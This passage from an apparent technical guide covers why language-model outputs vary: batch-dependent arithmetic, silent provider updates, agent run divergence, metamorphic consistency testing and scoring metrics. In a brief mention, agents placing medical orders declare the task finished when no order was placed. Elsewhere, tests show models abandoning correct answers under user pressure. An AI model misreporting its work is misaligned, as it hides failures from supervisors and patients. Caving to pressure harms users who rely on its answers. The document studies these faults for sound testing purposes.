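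Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This split could only produce two versions, so later near-ties between candidate tokens must have produced most of the 80. The split is also harmless, because Queens is part of New York City. Outputs differ in wording much more often than in the answer they give.

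In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how soon replies to the same request diverged. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that was handling other requests, and compared the 512-token replies. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched to the end. After the first difference, the next one usually followed almost immediately.

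How often a model's output changes depends on how often its top options are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the other requests in the batch, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. This affects sampled replies too, because a shift in the probabilities can change which token a given random number selects. Long replies offer more chances for a near-tie, whereas an image classifier has only one because it computes a single set of scores.

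### Number formats and hardware

Many models run in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. Just above 1, the numbers it can represent are about 0.008 apart. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is less than half the gap and the total rounds back down. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

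Researchers measured the effect by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 runtime configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or about three problems. On MATH500, a second set of problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. The length of its replies was much less stable, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens for the same AIME problem.

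On MATH500, over 90% of this model's replies differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

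Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation and quotes their passage as an example of it. The disagreement doesn't affect their measurements, because the experiment changed the batch size and hardware directly. However, the models they tested were small and are now old, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive.

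### Batch-invariant arithmetic and its cost

A server is *batch invariant* if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests it processes at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

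The new kernels are slower because they can no longer divide up the work in whichever way is fastest. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improved version, which the lab had not put much effort into optimising, took 42 seconds.

vLLM and its competitor SGLang have since added deterministic modes of their own. These can slow down users who have no need for them. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When just one of the 11 required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

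Both groups found faster methods, which rely on most ordinary kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same. Zhao and colleagues' system processes each prompt separately, then fills the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. This raised output by 15 to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates the latest ones in a batch of fixed size. If a token differs, the system returns to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction, and requests that don't need a deterministic reply skip the check.

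Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server. It may also read a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore use a broader definition: a system is deterministic if the same prompt and the same random state always produce scores that are identical to the last bit, for a fixed model and set-up. They tested two deterministic configurations of vLLM and two of SGLang. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category, and the two vLLM configurations matched in none of 90 comparisons when the prompt arrived in pieces of different sizes. (A mismatch in the scores does not always change the text.)

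Zhao and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They support this result with a mathematical proof, which assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones. Deterministic serving is therefore achievable, but a setting labelled "deterministic" does not prove that a system provides it. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover different hardware, kernel versions or number formats.

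### Changes behind the same name

The reply can also change because the provider has changed the system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term *silent update* for an undisclosed change that affects a system's behaviour. The change may be in the model's weights, the hidden instructions, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model handles which request. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because these settings only control how one version picks its tokens.

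Some model names are designed to stay the same while the version they refer to changes. The name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it has gone through several versions. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluation. A buyer who wants to retest after every update may therefore not know when an update has happened.

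*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to AI services from outside the provider. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each of 189 services at 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the service hasn't changed, as GPT-4.1's did when the whole prompt was the letter "x", so the method compares averages over several requests. At six of the providers, the researchers found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new chips or software, and it only works where the provider reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the services the researchers could reach revealed them.

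Not all changes are the provider's decision. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions. Grok's provider blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A provider may also save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. This can be hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that, on small models, none of three statistical tests reliably detected the replacement of a Gemma or a Mistral model by its 8-bit version. Such a replacement probably makes little difference on average, but it can still change the output when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely.

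### Why agents amplify small differences

When a chatbot's reply diverges from one run to the next, the only new material in its context is the text it has written. An agent also acts on what it writes, so a different word can lead to a different command, which returns a different file, and every later step builds on that file.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by agents to fix problems in real software. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a function to Django, a library for building websites. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more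 of the code and succeeded.

Setting the temperature to zero only delayed such splits. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, still very early in a run. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten runs through the same 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not consistently narrow the gap.

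Repeated runs of other kinds of agent also diverge early. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on each of 120 faults in distributed systems and found that the runs often began by reading different parts of the code. Where the evidence was weak, this starting point could determine which explanation a run later tried to justify. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), agents that placed medical orders typically diverged at the first action in three of four test conditions. A Llama model produced 26 sets of repeated runs in which some runs placed an order and others did not. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent declared that it had finished, so a supervisor would have seen no sign of trouble.

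Runs that diverge can still reach the same fix, and some differences that look random may have a stable cause. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared 180 pairs of runs by compressed models at temperature zero and found that 80 pairs differed, 43 of them from the first step. Yet when the experimenters repeated one batch of 80 runs with different GPU software, every run was identical to the original. The output may have depended on when in the session the model received each task.

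Agents also depend on things outside the server. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a database from timing out. To replay a run, an operator needs a record of everything the agent's tools returned.

### The case for randomness

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic models in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They say that a language model defines a range of possible replies with different probabilities, and that fixing one reply per prompt hides the rest. A tester who sees a single safe reply may miss a dangerous one that appears once in a thousand runs. Determinism also helps an attacker, because a prompt that has worked once will keep working. Some methods also depend on varied replies, such as having a model solve a problem several times and taking the majority answer.

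Randomness can improve results even without a vote. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. But temperature made little difference for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero.

These are good arguments against relying on temperature zero and against testing each prompt once, but they are much weaker against a server that can reproduce its results. A tester can run a prompt on that server with 1,000 different seeds, see the range of replies, and then recreate any dangerous reply from its seed. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit reproducibility is valuable for debugging and some audits, but they object to making it the default. They would rather keep the meaning of the replies, and how often different replies occur, stable.

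It is useful to distinguish randomness that someone has chosen and logged from randomness that arises by accident on the server. Suppose a system schedules patrols around a base. An intruder could plan around a fixed schedule, so the system should draw the times at random. If the operator logs the seed, an investigator can later confirm that a gap in the patrols came from the draw and not from a fault. The operator has to keep the seed secret, since anyone who has it and knows the system can compute the schedule. Rounding errors are no substitute for such a draw. Nobody sets their probabilities, which can be very lopsided, as in the 992 to 8 split over Feynman's birthplace. They also leave no record, which makes it harder to check a declared output by re-running the model.

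Determinism removes repeat inconsistency but not input inconsistency. The definition Qin and colleagues use compares only requests with identical prompts, and they note that a system can satisfy it and still compute the wrong scores. A fully deterministic server could always answer "yes" to the question about butterflies for the original photograph and "no" for the copy shifted by two pixels. But determinism would make the fault easier to study. If a reworded question gets a different answer on such a server at temperature zero, the tester knows that the rewording caused it, without rerunning the original to rule out chance.

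## Choosing inputs that should get the same answer

When a reworded question gets a different answer, the system is at fault only if the rewording left the right answer unchanged. The reliability of a consistency test therefore depends on choosing pairs of inputs that should get the same answer.

### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers have long had to test programs without knowing the right output. For example, nobody can check by hand whether a program has found the shortest route between two towns on a large map. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, suggested running such a program again with the start and destination swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even if nobody knows the true distance. The tester still has to understand the problem, because the distances can correctly differ on a map with one-way streets.

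*Metamorphic testing* checks a system against rules of this kind. Each rule links a relation between inputs, $R_{in}$, to a relation that must then hold between the outputs of the system $f$:

$$R_{in}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{out}\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

One rule is that a system must give the same output for an input and its paraphrase. Other rules limit the direction in which the output may change. For example, adding praise to a film review must not make a system rate the review as less favourable. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built both types of rule into CheckList, a tool for testing language systems. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

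Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier research. They ran 36 of them on GPT-4 and two open models, all now old, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke a rule in 18% of tests on average. But the researchers examined 967 of these violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. For example, one rule that introduced spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?"

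Metamorphic testing also misses consistent errors. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the rule still held, often because the second answer was wrong in a similar way. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the rule failed, so checking only the original answer against an answer key would have found nothing. A tester who has an answer key should use both methods.

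### Building the test

1. Write down the decision that the system makes and every answer it may give, including "cannot tell".
2. List the facts that the decision depends on. Nothing else may affect the answer. People who know the job should agree on this list before anyone sees the system's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse a failure by calling the two inputs different.
3. Turn the list into rules. If the wording changes and the listed facts do not, the answer must stay the same. If the input gains a fact that supports the right answer, the system's confidence in that answer must not fall.
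4. Generate variants that each change one thing. Combined changes can come later, and they can do much more damage. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that some pairs of changes lowered a small model's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did.
5. Have people confirm that each variant is equivalent to the original, without showing them the system's answers.
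6. Add *control pairs*, in which a listed fact changes and the answer should change too.

Control pairs catch a system that ignores its input, as Electra did. Less extreme versions of this fault are common. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that image networks react too much to irrelevant changes and too little to many relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a trade-off between these two faults. Training a system to ignore small changes may therefore also make it ignore small changes that matter, and only the control pairs would reveal this.

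### An example: identifying a ship

Suppose a coastguard uses a language model to match sighting reports to a register of ships. Two ships in the register, the *Heron* and the *Petrel*, are both grey, about 60 metres long and have two masts. The *Heron* has a crane forward of the bridge, and the *Petrel* has one behind it. The system must answer "Heron", "Petrel", "neither" or "cannot tell". It receives this invented report:

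> At 06:40 a grey ship about 60 metres long, with two masts and a crane forward of the bridge, passed north of the lighthouse, heading east.

The right answer is "Heron", and it must stay the same as long as the report gives the same colour, length, number of masts and crane position.

| Input | What the system receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: paraphrase | "A grey vessel some 60 metres long steamed east, north of the lighthouse, at 06:40. It had two masts, and its crane stood ahead of the bridge." | Heron |
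| Valid: format | The same facts as a list: "Time: 06:40. Colour: grey. Length: about 60 m. Masts: 2. Crane: forward of bridge", and so on | Heron |
| Valid: language | A French translation, with "une grue en avant de la passerelle" for the crane | Heron |
| Valid: irrelevant detail | The original, followed by "The lighthouse keeper has a dog." | Heron |
| Valid: conversation history | The original, after an unrelated question about tide times | Heron |
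| Invalid | The original, but with "a crane near the bridge" | Cannot tell |
| Control | The original, but with "a crane behind the bridge" | Petrel |

A language model asked for a paraphrase could easily write "near the bridge". The paraphrase reads well and keeps nearly every word, but it loses the only fact that distinguishes the two ships. A system that changed its answer to "cannot tell" would be right, but a careless tester would record a fault. Once someone has corrected the expected answer to "cannot tell", this variant can serve as a second control.

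Someone who knows both French and ships needs to check the French version, because "passerelle" can also mean a gangway. A system that answers "Heron" every time passes all five valid variants but fails the control. To test a directional rule, the tester could add that the name on the stern began with H. This detail must not lower the probability the system gives to "Heron".

### Checking that variants are equivalent

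Testers often need thousands of variants, so they usually have one language model write them and another check them. In their rewording experiments, Faghih and colleagues first discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. When people judged about 1,250 pairs, agreement was 92 to 98%, depending on the dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 97 to 98% on 1,072 pairs for a similar procedure. The latter figure measures how often a person agreed with the automatic check, so we can't infer from it whether two people would agree with each other.

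Even a few per cent of wrongly matched pairs may be too many if the system rarely changes its answer. Suppose a system changes its answer on 5% of pairs, and 3% of all pairs are not really equivalent. If the system correctly changes its answer on all of those, more than half of the apparent faults are false alarms.

Rerunning the tests does not remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. This is expected, because a model that responds correctly to a change in meaning should do so every time. Testers should therefore read the most stable failures first, before reporting them as the most serious.

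Similarity scores are also weak evidence of equivalence. They compare numerical representations of two texts, and "a crane forward of the bridge" scores as very similar to "a crane behind the bridge", which means the opposite. For this reason, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) checks medical paraphrases with natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one text follows from another. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* describes another precaution, a prompt that tells the model writing the variants to avoid negations, which removes one easy way to reverse a meaning by accident.

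The risk of changing the meaning depends on the type of edit. In tests of *perturber* (2026), a program that generates variants, a judge model rated all pairs that differed only in formatting as having the same meaning, compared with 74% of pairs with word-level changes. The developers also measured how much of the text had changed, because the judge's approval is weak evidence when the two texts are nearly identical.

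Romanou and colleagues focused their checks on typos, deleted small words, and merged or split words. A judge model flagged damage to crucial information in only five of 2,400 cases, such as one where the change broke up "greater than" in a mathematical question. But three experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with the judge only 94% of the time, so people probably objected to a larger share of cases than the judge did. The experts also rated paraphrases, about 5% of which were deliberately bad to test whether the experts were paying attention and using the whole scale.

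### What each kind of variation reveals

| Variation | What a changed answer can reveal | How the test can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The system depends on particular words | The new wording drops, adds or reverses a fact |
| Format and spelling | It depends on layout or exact spelling | The change damages a number, formula or key term |
| Language | It is less capable or behaves differently in one language | The translation is ambiguous or unnatural |
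| Irrelevant detail | Material with no bearing on the decision distracts it | The detail is a real clue |
| Tool and data layout | It relies on the names or order of data fields | 04/05 changes from 4 May to 5 April |
| Conversation history | Earlier remarks influence it | An earlier remark changes what the user is asking for |
| Camera angle | It recognises only familiar views | The distinguishing part is out of view |
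| Light | It depends on colour or contrast | The picture is too dark for anyone to judge |
| Weather | It works only in clear conditions | Artificial fog or rain looks unlike the real thing |
| Occlusion (something blocks part of the view) | It relies on one visible part | The hidden part is the one that decides the answer |

A system can be stable under one kind of variation and unstable under another. Romanou and colleagues found that the worst word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice tests, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than ordinary users make. Each test ran only once, so some of the loss may be due to chance.

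The small effect of paraphrases on Claude may be misleading too. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. A test of how a system will behave in real use should therefore include rewordings by the people who will use it, with their abbreviations and half-finished sentences.

For agents, Rabanser and colleagues also altered the data that tools returned, by reordering fields, changing date formats and renaming command parameters. They found that these changes had almost no effect on most models, whereas paraphrases still caused trouble for some. They caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

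Sensor tests need a different check, because bad conditions destroy information. Photographs of a ship in clear air and light mist are equivalent as long as an expert can identify the ship in both. In thick fog the right answer is "cannot tell", and a system that still names the ship with high confidence is guessing or using a cue the expert missed. The tester can use a directional rule, such as that confidence should not rise as the fog thickens.

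A tester can photograph the same object in different conditions or alter one photograph by computer. Adding fog by computer leaves everything else the same, which helps to identify the cause of a failure, but the system may react to flaws in the simulation. Real photographs avoid that problem, although the light, angle and background often change along with the weather. A sensible approach is to use simulated changes to look for weaknesses and real photographs to confirm them.

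### StabilityBench: from single questions to conversations

Most tests ask each question in a fresh conversation, but real users chat, make mistakes and mention things about themselves. StabilityBench, which Kondrup and colleagues published in July 2026, places questions from existing tests inside conversations in two ways.

One method puts the original question at the end of a conversation with a simulated user. The conversation reveals the user's first language and sometimes whether they have health insurance. Its style is either assertive or apologetic, in simple or formal English.

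The other method adds one of four *baits*. The first is a false statement before the question, such as "Note: the area is 0" before a geometry problem. In the second and third, the user suggests a wrong answer afterwards or asks "Are you sure?" The fourth is a remark on the same topic that does not help with the answer.

The questions come from four tests:

- AIME, with 15 very hard mathematics problems
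- GSM8K, with school mathematics problems
- HealthBench, with medical questions, of which the researchers used 100
- StrongReject, with harmful requests that a model should refuse, of which they also used 100

They used the baits on all four tests but the simulated users only on HealthBench and StrongReject. The abstract gives a total of nine models, but the methods section lists ten: three from the GPT-5 family, four from Gemini and three from Mistral. All ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the results are averages over five runs.

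The *degradation rate* is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong in the conversation. The flip rate here is the share of all questions whose result changes in either direction. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right at first, but in conversation 12 of those 80 answers become wrong and 6 of the other 20 become right. The degradation rate is 12/80, or 15%, and the flip rate is 18/100, or 18%. On the two tests with graded answers, a flip means the grade changed by more than 0.3.

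Kondrup and colleagues observed degradation rates above 15% for all four baits in every model family. The added remark was the most damaging bait on HealthBench, at 27.2%. On StrongReject, only the false statement and the suggested wrong answer exceeded 10%, and the highest rate was 12.5%. Simulated users produced degradation rates of 2.5 to 12.5% on StrongReject and more than 17% in some cases on HealthBench. Flip rates were higher than degradation rates, so some answers also improved. The largest Mistral model was less stable than the smaller ones.

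These figures probably overstate the effect of the conversations. At a temperature of 0.7, some answers would change even if the question stayed the same, and Kondrup and colleagues do not report how many. On AIME, a single problem accounts for almost 7 percentage points.

The check that altered questions were equivalent to the originals is also weak. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and it accepted 93% of the altered questions from AIME, 99% from GSM8K and 100% from HealthBench as equivalent, but only 35% from StrongReject. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the judge refusing to process harmful requests. The judge also matched every altered question to its original, but this was easy because the conversation contained the original text.

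It is debatable whether adding a false hint to a question leaves it equivalent to the original. A user's claim cannot change the area of a rectangle, so the right answer to the geometry problem stays the same. But "Note: the area is 0" could also be read as a condition of the problem, in which case the conditions contradict each other and a good reply would point this out. "Are you sure?" is a new request to check the answer. A model that then abandons a correct answer has made a mistake, but the two inputs were not equivalent.

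It would be clearer to report the false statement, the wrong suggestion and "Are you sure?" separately, as tests of whether a user can mislead or pressure the model. Such tests are valuable for security because an adversary may plant false hints. The simulated users and the unhelpful remark come closer to testing input inconsistency. Even in those tests, a different answer can be justified. A doctor might reasonably recommend a cheaper treatment to an uninsured patient, so the tester has to decide for each question which details should be allowed to affect the answer.

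## Scoring consistency and deciding how many runs are enough

In this invented example, a tester gives the coastguard's ship-matching system four sighting reports. The system processes each report five times in its original wording, then once in each of five paraphrases that people have confirmed are equivalent.

| Report | Right answers in 5 runs of the original | Right answers on 5 paraphrases |
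|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

The system gets 12 of 20 right in each column, an accuracy of 60%. Whether it looks consistent depends on the measure.

### Scores for repeated runs

The *flip rate* between runs is the share of reports whose outcome changes when the system reads the same text again. The original wordings of B and C produced both right and wrong answers, so the flip rate is 2/4, or 50%. The flip rate grows with the number of runs. A report that the system gets right 98% of the time has a 10% chance of showing a flip in five runs and an 87% chance in 100 runs. Flip rates are therefore comparable only for the same number of runs.

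The chance that two runs disagree does not have this problem. If the system gets a report right with probability $p$, that chance is

$$d = 2p(1-p)$$

*Outcome consistency*, which Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, puts the same information on a scale from 0 (success and failure are equally likely) to 1 (the outcome is always the same):

$$C = 1 - 2d = (2p-1)^2$$

Five, four and three successes in five runs give consistency scores of 1, 0.36 and 0.04. Report D also scores 1, because five failures are as consistent as five successes, so the score needs to be reported with an accuracy figure. The average score over the four reports is 0.60.

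Estimating consistency from only five runs makes an erratic system look more consistent than it is. If $p$ is 0.5, the true consistency is 0, but the formula gives 0.2 on average when the tester estimates $p$ from five runs, because chance usually makes the observed split more uneven. Counting pairs of runs removes this bias. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so $d$ is 0.4 and the corrected consistency is 0.2 instead of 0.36.

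*Pass^k* is the probability that a system succeeds in all of $k$ attempts, and *pass@k* is the probability that it succeeds at least once. For one task with independent attempts, they are

$$p^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 8$, pass^k is about 0.43 and pass@k is almost 1. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a system that has to work every time.

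For a set of tasks, the tester should calculate pass^k for each task and average the results. There are ten ways to choose a group of three from a report's five runs. All three runs succeed in ten of these groups for A, four for B, one for C and none for D, so pass^3 averages 37.5%. Cubing the average accuracy would give 0.6³, or 21.6%, which is too low because it treats all the reports as equally hard. Pass@3 is 75%, since any three runs of A, B or C include at least one success.

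### Scores for equivalent inputs

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on originals}},\; 1\right)$$

The ship-matching system scores a perfect 1 because the changes in its results cancel out, as they did for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Report B fell from four right answers to one, while report D rose from none to three. Comparing the usual outcome for each report shows that B goes from right to wrong and D from wrong to right, so the flip rate between wordings is 50%.

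Capping the ratio at 1 causes a smaller problem. In a small test, chance losses lower the ratio but chance gains cannot raise it above 1, so a system unaffected by wording will score slightly below 1 on average.

A stricter measure is the *worst case* over a set of equivalent inputs. If $E_t$ is the set of wordings of task $t$, and $y(x)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score over $T$ tasks is

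$$W = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{x \in E_t} y(x)$$

A report counts toward the score only if the system gets every wording of it right. Only report A meets that standard across its paraphrases, so the score is 25%.

A task's worst-case score can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds wordings. A system that gets each wording right 98% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 50 wordings, even if the wording makes no difference. The tester should therefore state how many wordings they used and rerun the failures to see whether a particular wording causes them. A single paraphrase that changes the meaning can also ruin a task's score, so this measure needs the most careful checks that the wordings mean the same thing.

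All these scores treat an answer as either right or wrong. If the ship is the *Heron* and the answer changes from "Petrel" to "neither", both answers are wrong, so the scores show no flip. Someone who has to plan for the system's errors should also count changes in the answer itself.

### Differences between action sequences

Two runs of an agent can reach the same result by different routes. Suppose the ship-matching system is an agent. In one run it searches the register, opens a photograph, opens the ship's record and replies. In another it opens the record before the photograph.

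Rabanser and colleagues compare such runs in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs use the same mix of actions and 1 when they have no action in common. The second compares the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. They subtract each result from 1, so a score of 1 means the runs match on that measure.

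The two ship-matching runs score 1 for their mix of actions. They score 0.5 for order because turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements among four actions. The difference is harmless here, but it may matter if an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock. An interruption between those steps would leave the customer paying for something unavailable. Varying the actions or their order can also be useful, and Rabanser and colleagues let testers leave these two scores out of the overall result when flexibility matters more than consistency.

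A third score measures how much resource use varies between runs. The score is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of use across runs divided by mean use, averaged over resources such as time and money. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls for a request, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls for an identical one. An operator cannot budget for such an agent even if both answers are right.

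### Comparing replies in free text

When a system writes advice instead of choosing a label, the tester first has to decide which replies count as the same.

One approach is *embedding similarity*, which compares numerical representations of the texts, called embeddings. BERTScore, a common version that researchers have also used on models' advice in simulated military crises, works token by token. It matches every token $x_i$ in one reply with the most similar token $y_j$ in the other and averages the similarities:

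$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \; \text{sim}(x_i, y_j)$$

It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. Like the similarity scores for paraphrases, it can miss a reversed meaning, such as the difference between "Board the *Heron* at dawn" and "Do not board the *Heron* at dawn". It can also give a low score to a short reply and a long one that recommend the same thing. A tester who sees only the average score cannot tell whether the advice changed.

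*Clustering by meaning* sorts the replies into groups and measures how they spread across them. One method, semantic entropy, puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_g$ is the share of replies in group $g$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. Twenty replies that split evenly into two groups give 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2. This method can mistake detail for disagreement. "Board the *Heron* at dawn with two boats" implies "Board the *Heron* at dawn", but the reverse is not true, so the two replies may end up in different groups.

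Clustering on embeddings can split the replies even more finely. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) collected 20 replies from each of 29 models to each of 175 short questions, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. Embedding clustering split each set of 20 replies into 6.3 groups on average, while a language model judge found 1.5.

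The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 replies together and sorted them into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold at once. Model judges can handle negation and differences in length, but earlier research found that the order of the replies can influence them, that they favour longer answers and that they may prefer their own output. Graham and colleagues therefore shuffled the replies and repeated the judging. They also tried a smaller judge and made 87 artificial sets of replies with a known grouping. The judge sorted all of these sets correctly, including some where only one reply in 20 differed.

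On the real replies, two rounds of judging agreed 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several. Depending on the model, 6 to 29% of the questions put to ordinary frontier models produced more than one position, so for the most consistent models the judge's own variation could be as large as the effect it measures. None of the checks compared the judge with human readers. The judge's instructions also discouraged it from finding contradictions without a concrete reason, so it probably missed subtle ones.

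Entropy can also separate input inconsistency from repeat inconsistency. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. With $G$ for the group of a reply and $V$ for the framing, the total spread splits into two parts:

$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V)$$

The first part is the spread that appears only when the tester combines replies from different framings. The second is the average spread among replies to the same framing. If a model always says "yes" to the neutral version and "no" to the version with a threat, all the spread is in the first part. Wherever the models showed much spread, the second part was several times larger, so most of the variation was due to chance.

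Even a correct count of different positions does not prove that something is wrong with the model. Graham and colleagues note that the differences can also come from ambiguity or indifference. In one experiment they cite, models forced to choose which nation's citizens to save picked each nation with some probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A consistency test should therefore let the model say that it has no preference or cannot tell.

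### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a system fails each run with probability $q$ and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would still happen one time in twenty:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for large $n$ but too pessimistic for very small tests. The table gives the exact results, rounded.

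| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If a system completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 runs. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the bound looks good will claim a lower failure rate than the test supports.

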